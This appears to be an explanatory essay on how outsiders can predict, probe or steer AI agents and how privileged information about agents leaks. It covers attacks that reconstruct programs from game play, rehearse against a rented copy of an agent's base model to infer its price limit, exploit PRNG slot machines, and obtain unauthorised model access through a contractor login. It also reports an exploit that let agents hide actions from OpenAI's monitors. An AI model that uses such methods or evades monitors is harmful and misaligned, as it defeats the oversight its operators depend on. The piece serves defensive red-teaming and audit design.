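| Rent the same base model | The model's name, and a good guess at the agent's instructions and memory | Nothing if anyone can rent the model, but private fine-tuning makes the copy less accurate |

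Keeping an agent's weights secret prevents an outsider from running an exact copy of it or using gradients to search for a phrase that makes it give in.

### Rebuilding a program from its games

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can reconstruct a hidden program from its behaviour. It used 75 programs, 15 for each of five games: poker, a snake game and three kinds of simulated battle. Other language models had written the programs for competitions, and the longest was about 500 lines.

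The model playing the outsider watched a hidden program in 20 games against various opponents. It then wrote its own version, looked at where the two programs' moves differed, and revised its code. It did this for five rounds, with new games each time. In each round, it could also write up to five opponents designed to provoke revealing moves.

The score is the share of the initial disagreement that the outsider removed. For example, if the outsider's simple starting program differed from the target on 50% of moves and its best version differed on 14%, the score is 72%. In some games a near miss counts as a smaller error, so betting 90 chips when the target bet 100 is penalized less than folding.

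The twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the gap on average. The best, GPT-5, cost between $1 and $3 per target, while Gemma 4 31B closed 51% for about six cents. GPT-5.5 reached 83% with more elaborate coding software and more reasoning effort. These scores count each outsider's best version from any round, and later edits often made a version worse. A real attacker would have to set aside some recorded games to test which version was best.

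Watching was almost as informative as probing. GPT-5's average distance from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.15 with probes and 0.16 without. Probes helped DeepSeek v4 Pro more, reducing its distance from 0.26 to 0.20, but weaker models often wasted them on opponents that did nothing. Programs that played better were no harder to reconstruct, so a developer can't count on an agent's skill to hide its strategy.

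Rahmani and colleagues then checked whether a reconstruction helps an opponent win. Five models wrote strategies to beat 20 of the targets and revised them over five rounds after seeing the results. Some attempts began with only the rules of the game, some with the reconstructed program as well, and some with the target's true code. All five models won more often with the reconstruction than without it, and more often still with the true code. Weaker models gained the most. GPT-5 gained little overall, because it soon found good strategies from its own results.

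The tournament used the targets that the outsiders had reconstructed most accurately, so a typical reconstruction would be less useful. But the instructions discouraged fragile tricks that would work only against the exact code, and a real attacker would use those. The targets were also fixed programs that didn't randomise, learn or hide their strategies, so the experiment didn't test any defence.

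### Reading a language model's play

A short program can describe a language model's choices in a simple game surprisingly well, even though those choices come from billions of weights. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four language models play rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against every bot, making 90,000 choices in all.

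They then used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score well. Each program took the moves and results so far and gave a probability for the player's next move. AlphaEvolve favoured programs that were both accurate and simple.

The resulting programs predicted the models' moves much better than assuming each move had a one-third chance, and at least as well as a neural network trained on the same games. The programs were also readable. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro counts how often the opponent makes each move after each previous move, uses those counts to forecast the next move, and combines the forecast with a running estimate of what each reply earns. An opponent who had read the program could play rock after paper for 50 rounds, then break the pattern once Gemini's replies depended on it.

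Wang and colleagues did not try such an attack. All of their bots had patterns to exploit, which gave the models good reason not to play randomly. The models might be less predictable against an opponent without patterns. The programs describe the models' behaviour and may not match how the models compute their moves, but an opponent trying to win needs only the description.

An outsider needs even less if the agent follows a familiar strategy. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy et al., 2025) trained classifiers to recognise four strategies in the prisoner's dilemma: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat (copy the other player's last move) and win-stay, lose-shift (repeat a move that went well and change one that went badly). The best classifier was about 94% accurate when 5% of the moves were errors.

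That figure comes from artificial players that followed one of the four strategies. Huynh and colleagues also applied the classifier to ten-round games between language models, and labelled 46.5% of the play by Llama 3.1 405B as win-stay, lose-shift. Nobody knows the correct labels for those games, so the classifier may be less accurate on them. The models are also now old.

If both players have cooperated in every round, three of the four strategies look the same, however long an outsider watches. An opponent can tell them apart by defecting once and then cooperating again. The table uses the earlier payoffs: 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a player who defects alone.

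| Agent's strategy | Next move after the defection | Move after that | What an opponent gains by always defecting instead of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 a round |
| Tit-for-tat | Defect | Cooperate | 2 in the first round, then a loss of 2 in every round |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Defect | Defect | Nothing on average, because the agent defects every other round |

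The probe identifies all three strategies equally well, but only an agent that always cooperates offers the opponent a lasting profit.

### Steering an agent that learns

The theory of regret shows that an opponent can both predict and steer some learning algorithms. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this by training one language model, the "shaper", to exploit another that was also learning.

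The shaper saw the last moves and a running count of past outcomes, but nothing inside the learner. The learner updated its weights after each block of 20 rounds. The shaper updated its own only after five blocks, and training rewarded it for its total score across all five. It could therefore learn to accept a poor result early if this made the learner easier to exploit later.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
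|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The figures are average payoffs per round after training. In matching pennies, a player who chooses heads or tails with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. The learner lost about 99.5% of rounds, so its choices must have become almost completely predictable to the shaper.

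All the players were versions of gemma-2-2b-it, a very small model, and they chose between two moves without talking to each other. Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't test larger models, which might be harder to manipulate or better at manipulating others. The shaper also practised over hundreds of training passes, whereas a seller might meet a purchasing agent only a few times.

Preventing all such influence would also rule out influence that helps both players. In a stag hunt, where both players do best if they coordinate, two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, but with a shaper, both players averaged 3.96.

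### Two dozen spins of a slot machine

Criminals have used the same combination of a known rule and a few observations to beat slot machines. Russia outlawed gambling in 2009, and its casinos sold off thousands of machines cheaply. According to Riverfront Times' *How St. Louis Casinos Busted a Russian Crime Ring Targeting Slot Machines* (2017), which draws on reporting by Wired, a group in St Petersburg obtained an older but widely used machine, the Aristocrat Mark VI, and its source code. They used both to figure out how the machine's random number generator worked.

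The group then sent people to casinos abroad. A player filmed about two dozen spins and sent the video to St Petersburg, where colleagues calculated when the machine was likely to pay out. They sent back a list of times, and an app made the player's phone vibrate about a quarter of a second before each one, to allow for reaction time.

In June 2014, investigators in St Louis noticed that some casino machines were paying out too much. Surveillance video showed a man turning stakes of $20 to $60 into as much as $1,300, and winning just over $21,000 in two days. He came back in December with three other men, and security spotted them. Three of the four pleaded guilty and were sentenced to two years in prison.

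The indictment supports the core of the story. According to a summary by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Missouri, *Four Russian Nationals Indicted On Fraud Charges*, the men used devices that communicated with a foreign server to predict Mark VI machines, and targeted at least ten casinos. Other details are less certain. The federal prosecutor in St Louis told Riverfront Times that investigators thought one trip could earn around $100,000. A casino security consultant, quoted from Wired by the cryptographer Schneier in *Predicting a Slot Machine's PRNG* (2017), thought a team of four could make over $250,000 in a week. Schneier wrote in *Hacking Slot Machines by Reverse-Engineering the Random Number Generators* (2017) that he had no idea how much of a later Wired story about the group was true.

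The attack worked because the machine's "random" numbers came from a fixed rule. The generator holds a number, called its state, and the rule turns each state into the next. Anyone who knows the rule and the current state can calculate every later state, unless something unpredictable enters the calculation. The attackers learned the rule from second-hand machines and worked out the state from filmed spins.

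Two dozen spins can be enough to identify the generator's state. Suppose the generator has 2<sup>64</sup> possible states and each spin shows one of eight equally likely results. Then 24 spins can turn out in 8<sup>24</sup> = 2<sup>72</sup> ways, 256 times the number of states, so a wrong state is very unlikely to match the whole film. The group could use its forecast because the result depended on when the player pressed the button.

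Schneier suggested a generator that also takes in unpredictable events from its surroundings. A keyed function like the guard's would also have worked.

### Renting the same model

If a purchasing agent runs on a commercial language model, a seller can rent the same model, which is easier than obtaining a used slot machine. The model corresponds to the slot machine's rule. The machine's state corresponds to everything else that affects the agent's next reply, including its instructions, its memory and the conversation so far. The seller can see the conversation but has to guess the rest.

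Suppose the seller thinks the agent's price limit is either $80 or $100, with equal probability. It gives the rented model each limit in turn and replays the negotiation many times. With the $80 limit, the copy refuses an offer of $85 in 99% of runs. With the $100 limit, it refuses in 30% of runs, in the hope of a better price. If the real agent refuses, the probability that its limit is $80 rises from 50% to

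0.99 / (0.99 + 0.30) ≈ 77%.

A second refusal under the same conditions raises it to 92%. The seller can then rehearse its next offer against a copy of the agent with the $80 limit. The seller has not seen the agent's instructions, and the real agent has answered only two offers.

The agent differs from the slot machine in two ways. Its operator adds new random numbers to each choice of words, so the copy gives only the probability of a reply. The agent's instructions and memory can also take far more forms than a slot machine's state, so the seller won't reconstruct them word for word, though it may not need to if only the price limit matters.

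The exact wording sometimes matters. Huynh and colleagues found that the same model could play a game very differently in English and Vietnamese, with the same rules and payoffs. So a copy with the right limit but the wrong instructions could mislead the seller. None of the four experiments gave the outsider a copy of the target's own base model, so they don't show how accurate this method would be.

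### Measuring what an opponent gains

The principal can find out how exposed its agent is by hiring a red team, a group that plays the part of an adversary.

1. Set a budget of observations. Estimate how many of the agent's decisions a real opponent could see, and how often it could deal with the agent. Treat sellers who might compare notes as a single opponent.
2. Give the red team that budget, the public documents and any model it can rent, but no privileged access.
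3. Have it build a predictor and forecast decisions it hasn't seen. Score the forecasts in the same way as the overseer's, and compare them with a simple rule, such as always naming the agent's most common action.
4. Let the red team act on its forecasts. Compare what it earns with what an equally skilled opponent earns without having watched the agent, and with what one earns after reading the agent's true policy.
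5. Repeat the test with smaller and larger budgets, and subtract what the watching cost.
6. Run it again whenever the agent changes, and from time to time even if nobody has changed it on purpose.

The money in step 4 matters more than the accuracy in step 3. Take the guard that covers site A with probability 2/3. An attacker who wants to be 95% sure of estimating this frequency to within 0.05 has to watch for about

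1.96² × (2/3 × 1/3) / 0.05² ≈ 340 nights.

After almost a year of work, the attacker has gained nothing, because an attack on either site still does 2/3 of a unit of damage on average.

Now suppose the guard drifts and covers A with probability 0.8. The attacker strikes B every night and does 0.8 units of damage on average. A drift of the same size in the other direction would expose the more valuable site and raise the average loss to 0.93.

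The attacker can exploit the drift after far fewer than 340 nights, because it only has to know whether the frequency is above or below 2/3. An attacker that watches for 25 nights and strikes B if the guard was at A on at least 17 of them will choose correctly about 95% of the time. A red team that decided how long to watch based on the precision of the estimate would miss this faster attack.

It could also miss a pattern in the order of the nights. For example, a guard might cover A on two-thirds of nights but never cover B twice in a row. After a night at B, the guard always goes to A, so the attacker strikes B and does 1 unit of damage. After a night at A, the guard is equally likely to go to either site, so the attacker strikes A and does 2 × 1/2 = 1 unit on average.

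| Guard's behaviour | Highest share of nights anyone could predict correctly | Average loss to an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| At A with probability 2/3 every night | 67% | 0.67 |
| At A with probability 0.8 every night | 80% | 0.80 |
| At A on two-thirds of nights, never at B twice in a row | 67% | 1.00 |

The guard with the pattern is no easier to predict by this measure than the one that randomises properly, but it loses 50% more. A score based on probabilities would show the difference in predictability, but not how much more the guard loses because of it.

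For a purchasing agent, step 4 gives a figure in dollars. Suppose sellers who have studied the agent get $88 for a part on average, while equally skilled sellers who haven't studied it get $80. The agent's behaviour then costs its principal $8 a part, or $8,000 a year if it buys 1,000 parts. The principal can compare this with the price of a defence.

### What the defences cost

Randomising protects the guard, but a language model that chooses its own moves may follow patterns like those Wang and colleagues found, so a separate program should make the random choices. Randomising also works only when the principal can accept more than one action. If the purchasing agent refused a fifth of good offers at random to hide its limit, and each lost deal would have been worth $20 to the principal, the refusals would cost an average of $4 per good offer. They would be worthwhile only if they reduced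 the $8 leak by more than half.

An operator could also switch between base models so that an outsider's records go out of date, but Wang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this would work for long. They took the programs that described Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, and adjusted each program's settings to fit the other models' games. Each adjusted program predicted the other models almost as well as those models' own programs did. An outsider who could predict one of these models would therefore only need to retune its predictor for another.

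GPT OSS 120B behaved differently from the other three, but it also played worse, and its win rate fell as the games went on. An operator that wants variety may have to accept a weaker agent. The overseer also has to audit every model in the rotation. If the operator picks among the models at random, the rotation is another mixed strategy, and a patient outsider can learn its overall frequencies too.

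Limits on queries slow probing. For example, the retailer could consider only three offers from each seller per week, or require sellers to prove their identity so that they can't return under new names. Honest sellers would also have fewer chances to reach a deal. Rahmani and colleagues' experiments suggest that such limits achieve little if outsiders can still watch the agent deal with others, because most models learned nearly as much without probing. The retailer would also have to keep its negotiations private, and even then sellers could tell each other what they had learned.

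Overseers can also watch for unusual losses, which is how investigators discovered the slot-machine scheme. But the consultant quoted by Schneier said that the players tried to keep their winnings below $1,000 a machine to avoid suspicion. A careful opponent can similarly take a little from each of many agents.

Accepting occasional losses sometimes costs less than preventing them. According to a Wired passage quoted in Boing Boing (2017), newer slot machines used encryption to protect their random number generators, but most casinos couldn't afford them. As long as customers liked the old machines, it made financial sense for casinos to keep them and occasionally lose money to cheats.

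The guard's operator can read the probability directly in the guard's program, so it can correct a drift to 0.8 on the first night, weeks before an attacker who sees only the guard's positions could be confident that anything had changed.

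## Keeping privileged disclosures from leaking

The operator loses its advantage over an adversary if its private information about the agent leaks. An adversary who can't predict the agent by watching it may find it easier to bribe, hack or hire someone who can.

| Route | How a seller might learn a purchasing agent's price limit | Why it is hard to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt insider | An auditor sells the limit | The auditor is entitled to see it |
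| Breached holder | Hackers copy the auditor's files | The principal doesn't run the auditor's security |
| Contractor's credentials | Someone uses a testing company's login to question the agent | The login is genuine |
| Staff who move to a rival | A former evaluator takes a job with the seller | Nobody can erase a memory |
| Inference from the overseer's conduct | The seller notices how much cash the principal has set aside | Nobody has disclosed anything |

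### The examiner who cheated at keno

Ronald Harris worked for Nevada's Gaming Control Board, whose agents visit casinos to check that the machines work properly. According to the Las Vegas Sun, he secretly wrote a program for the laptops the agents used for these checks. When an agent connected a laptop to a slot machine, the program altered the machine to pay a jackpot to anyone who bet coins in a particular sequence.

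By late 1994, Harris had another program that could predict the results of some poker and keno machines without tampering with them. That December, he and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, used it to win $10,000 from a Las Vegas keno machine in less than five minutes. They then won a $100,000 keno prize in Atlantic City. Officers arrested McNeal at the casino before it paid, and arrested Harris when he landed back in Las Vegas. In January 1998, a judge sentenced Harris to seven years in prison.

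The prosecutor used tax forms to put the illegal jackpots at $42,000 or more, and said nobody knew the real total. Harris's lawyer said his client had made only $15,000. The state's confidential recordings of its interviews with Harris also leaked, and ABC broadcast them.

A ban on copying documents would not have stopped either scheme. A second examiner could have uncovered the first by comparing the laptops' software with an approved version, as auditors do when they check the hash of an enclave's program against the approved hash. The prediction program in the second scheme left no trace on the machines, so a casino could have detected it only by noticing unusual winnings.

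### A contractor's login and a guessed address

Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview so good at exploiting software flaws that it let only selected organisations use it. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had also gained access. They did so on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

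TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'* explains that one member of the group had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work on behalf of another company. The group still had to find Mythos online, so it guessed the address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models, using details from a data breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers.

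Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that hackers had earlier reached Mercor through a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. Anthropic could have vetted its evaluation contractor thoroughly without looking at LiteLLM.

The group reportedly asked Mythos only for harmless things, such as simple websites, partly to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems. But a lack of suspicious activity isn't very reassuring, because someone who wanted to rehearse against an agent built on Mythos could also have made every request look ordinary.

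### Leaks without a thief

AI companies also worry that evaluators working in their offices will take secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, though it reports no case of this happening. An evaluator who knows that one company's agent makes concessions as a deadline approaches can't easily forget it when planning a negotiation for a new employer.

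An overseer can also reveal a secret by acting on it. *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) studies attackers who start with a rough idea of a secret and refine it by observing something that depends on the secret. For example, the time a computer takes to decrypt a message can help an attacker narrow down the key.

Randomness can hide the connection between an answer and the private information behind it. In one example, Don wants to know whether he is richer than Alice, so a trusted server compares their figures and sends him the answer. Alice may intercept it, and she can choose the figure she submits to learn as much as possible about Don's wealth. Don therefore picks one of two questions at random for the server to answer. He knows which question he picked, but Alice doesn't, so the answer is less useful to her.

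The principal who sends repair crews to the guarded site has a similar problem. Suppose a crew goes out on 36 nights of a 360-night season, and the attacker sees the van before striking. The attacker then knows the guard's position on those nights, which adds 36 × 2/3 = 24 units to the principal's expected loss. Sending an empty van to the other site at the same time would hide the position completely, and is worth doing if each decoy trip costs less than 2/3 of a unit.

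### What a leak costs the guard

Suppose the attacker learns the guard's choice with probability *q* each night. The average loss is 4/3 on nights when the attacker knows the choice and 2/3 on the others, so overall it is

(1 − *q*) × 2/3 + *q* × 4/3 = (2/3)(1 + *q*).

A guard that always covers A loses 1 a night, whatever leaks.

| Chance that the choice leaks | Loss if the guard randomises | Loss if it always covers A |
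|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1 |

Randomising is better until *q* reaches 1/2, and always covering A is better after that. A compromise, such as covering A 80% of the time, doesn't help. If the guard covers A with probability *p*, where *p* is at least 2/3, an uninformed attacker strikes B and does *p* units of damage on average. An informed one does *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 2 = 2 − *p*. The expected loss is therefore

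(1 − *q*)*p* + *q*(2 − *p*) = 2*q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*.

When *q* is below 1/2, this increases with *p*, so the guard should keep *p* at 2/3. When *q* is above 1/2, it decreases with *p*, so the guard should always cover A. Reducing *p* below 2/3 would help both kinds of attacker.

The formula assumes that the attacker strikes every night. A patient attacker with only one strike can wait for a night when the choice leaks and the guard is at B, then hit A for 2 units. If the choice leaks on 5% of nights, such a night occurs once every 60 nights on average. A principal who fears one large attack more than many small ones may therefore prefer to always cover A, even when leaks are rare.

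An undetected leak is more harmful than a known one because the operator does nothing about it. For example, a thief who copies the guard's key without being noticed can predict every choice for the next 90 nights.

| What the operator does | Expected loss over 90 nights |
|---|---|
| Notices at once and replaces the key | 60 |
| Notices at once but can't replace the key, so always covers A | 90 |
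| Doesn't notice | 120 |

The operator can check for a leak by tracking how often the attacker succeeds. An attacker who doesn't know the guard's choice can do no better than always striking B, which is unguarded two nights in three. Eight successful strikes in a row would happen by luck less than 4% of the time.

A careful thief would sometimes fail on purpose. If he struck A on half of the nights when the guard was there, he would succeed on two nights in three, like a lucky guesser. But he would still do an average of 1 unit of damage a night instead of 2/3, so the operator should track the damage as well as the number of successful strikes.

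### When only one site leaks

An attacker often learns only part of a plan. For example, a corrupt site manager may know whether a guard is coming tonight but nothing about the other sites. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies what the defender should do about such partial leaks.

In their example, two guards protect four sites. If the attacker strikes site 1 or 2, the defender's payoff is 1 if that site is guarded and −2 if it isn't. For sites 3 and 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. If nothing leaks, the defender does best to guard sites 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each and sites 3 and 4 one-third of the time each. Its average payoff is then 0 wherever the attacker strikes.

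If the attacker always learns whether site 1 is guarded before choosing a target, the result depends on which sites the defender guards together.

| Defender's plan | How often site 1 is guarded | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sites 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time, sites 3 and 4 otherwise | 67% | −1.33 |
| All six pairs, with sites 1 and 2 the most common | 67% | −0.89 |
| Site 1 always, plus site 2 (5/9 of the time), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | 100% | −0.33 |

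Under the first plan, an attacker who watches site 1 can infer where both guards are. The second plan guards each site exactly as often but makes the guards' positions harder to infer, so an auditor who checked only those frequencies would see no difference between the two. The third plan is the best possible because site 1 always has a guard, so the attacker learns nothing by watching it.

Finding the best plan is much harder when there are many sites. The defender would otherwise only have to decide how often to guard each site, but with a leak it also has to decide how often to guard each pair together. Xu and colleagues prove that a central step in the calculation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. The step is as hard as choosing a team of a given size from a large group of people so that the team has as many friendships among its members as possible.

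The calculation is manageable if only a few sites can leak. There are 184,756 ways to guard ten of 20 sites, but if only five sites can leak, the hard step requires checking at most 32 combinations of those five. If any site can leak, Xu and colleagues suggest keeping the usual coverage rates but spreading them over as many combinations as possible. The standard method they compared this with uses at most 21 combinations for 20 sites, so an attacker who sees one site can rule out many of them.

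They tested these methods on payoffs from Los Angeles airport, simplified to a zero-sum game against one type of attacker, and on simulated games with 20 sites and ten guards. A leak from a single site caused a large loss. Planning for it with the optimal method cut that loss by about half in the simulated games and by about a third on the airport data. When any site could leak, spreading the guards over many combinations did almost as well as the optimal method in the simulated games. Spreading the guards this way took seconds, while the optimal method took about three minutes per game.

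The defender has to know which sites might leak and how often. Experts can estimate this for physical surveillance, but an operator who hasn't noticed a corrupt manager will leave that manager's site out of the calculation.

### Limiting who knows, and for how long

Even trustworthy overseers add up to a serious risk if there are enough of them. Suppose 20 people hold the same secret and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

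1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 33%.

Over five years, it rises to 87%. With only five holders, it is about 10% a year.

Anthropic is trying to limit how many evaluators hold its most sensitive material. According to CNA, the company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier get only what they need for a narrow investigation. OpenAI's four evaluators can receive source code and saved versions of its models where their work requires it, ITPro reports. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If each of the six had an independent 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. But having too few holders is also risky, because a lone examiner has no colleague who could notice something wrong.

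Making secrets expire helps because a leak does no harm once the secret stops working. If those 20 people hold a key that works for only one month, the chance of a harmful leak falls from 33% to about 3%. A login can also expire, but its holder will remember whatever they learned while it worked.

Split custody gives each holder a piece of the secret that is useless alone, like the shares in secure multi-party computation. If two holders each have an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance that both leak that year is 0.04%. But if both store their pieces with the same contractor, and it has a 1% yearly chance of a breach, the risk is at least 1%, or at least 25 times as high. The Mythos case suggests that such shared weak points can be hard to see.

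Using the secret also requires combining the pieces. An auditor who checks an offer against the price limit will then know the whole limit, unless a sealed program does the comparison. Split custody works best for things that overseers seldom use, such as a master key or an archive of old models.

Having reviewers read sensitive material on site makes it harder for them to take copies. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI let one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examine its system for monitoring agents. Both had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This protects a model's weights well, because nobody can memorise them, but it does little to protect a price limit or the basic idea of a new design, which a visitor can remember.

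Marking each holder's copy of a document with slightly different wording helps identify who leaked it. If a document has five places where either of two wordings would work, there are 32 possible versions, enough to give each of 20 holders a different one. However, two dishonest holders can compare their copies and change the places where they differ to hide the source. The marks also don't help if the thief never shows the document to anyone. To catch such a thief, the principal could run a decoy purchasing agent and give each holder a different false price limit for it. If a seller asks the decoy for exactly $92.40, the principal can question the holder who was given that limit.

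One measure Reuters reported, a ban on working for two laboratories at once, wouldn't stop an evaluator from finishing at one laboratory and starting at the other the next day. A waiting period would, but it should last only as long as the secret is useful. A price limit stops being useful when the deal closes, but a training method may be useful for years, and few good evaluators could wait that long.

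### What can be replaced after a leak

An operator can replace a leaked key in minutes because the new key is independent of the old one. The guard's policy doesn't change, so what the auditor has verified about it remains true.

A disposition, a lasting tendency in the agent's behavior, is much harder to replace. Suppose sellers learn that a purchasing agent gives in whenever they threaten to walk away. The tendency comes from the model's weights, so the developer has to retrain the model or switch to a different one. New instructions might help for a while, but sellers can look for other wordings of the threat that still work. Changing the model also invalidates any audit, proof or enclave report tied to the old weights, and the new model may have new weaknesses.

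| What leaked | How to cancel the leak | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| The guard's key | Issue a new one | Minutes |
| A contractor's login | Revoke it | Minutes |
| The price limit for one purchase | Change it, if the budget allows | Hours or days |
| A disposition | Retrain or replace the model, then audit it again | Weeks or months |
| A method of building or training models | None | Never |

A leaked disposition can also affect many principals at once, because thousands of agents may run on the same model. A designer can prepare by keeping as many secrets as possible in parts that are easy to replace. If a separate program makes the random choices and blocks offers above the limit, a seller who knows the agent's habits may still get a better price, but never one above the limit. Cryptographers follow a similar 19th-century rule that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything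 about it except the key.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The company dismissed all three a week later. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of giving an outside researcher information about its models' internal designs.

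On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and within weeks the company was investigating the leak. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, as the suspected source. Greenblatt denies being the source.

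OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In its statement, which Financial Express published, the company also mentions a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but doesn't say what it was.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details. Balesni says he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an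 executive's inbox, which she had asked the company to remove.

Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it found a leak or punished people for working closely with an overseer. In an earlier case in 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. A company may have legal reasons not to discuss former staff, and a full explanation could repeat the secret. But employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same.

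Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. In a letter published on 8 October, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set clear rules for how staff may work with such groups. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls those rules a key early test of the company's promises. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but with a narrow scope.

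The suspected leak concerned information that an overseer might badly need. If a new design hides a model's reasoning, a rival could copy the design, but an auditor has to know that monitors can no longer see that reasoning. Balesni says he wrote a proposal for companies to avoid such designs and, with OpenAI's permission to discuss it, gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets. A company can often separate what overseers need to know from its secrets in this way. For example, it could publish how much misconduct its monitors catch without describing the model's architecture.

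Confidentiality can also last longer than the reason for it. In their summer review, METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI had good reason to keep the details secret until it fixed the flaw. It later said it had patched everything that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary with redactions, and the evaluators could not release the redacted material on their own. An agreement could set a date on which the details become public unless the company persuades an independent reviewer that they are still dangerous.

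Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, as a reason for dismissing them. OpenAI says that it had not approved Signal and that there were other reasons for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, since a thief can't steal a deleted message. But an accused employee also can't use deleted messages to show that they kept the company's secrets. An approved channel could keep encrypted records that the company and an independent reviewer could open only together. This would protect the company's secrets and preserve evidence that might clear the employee.
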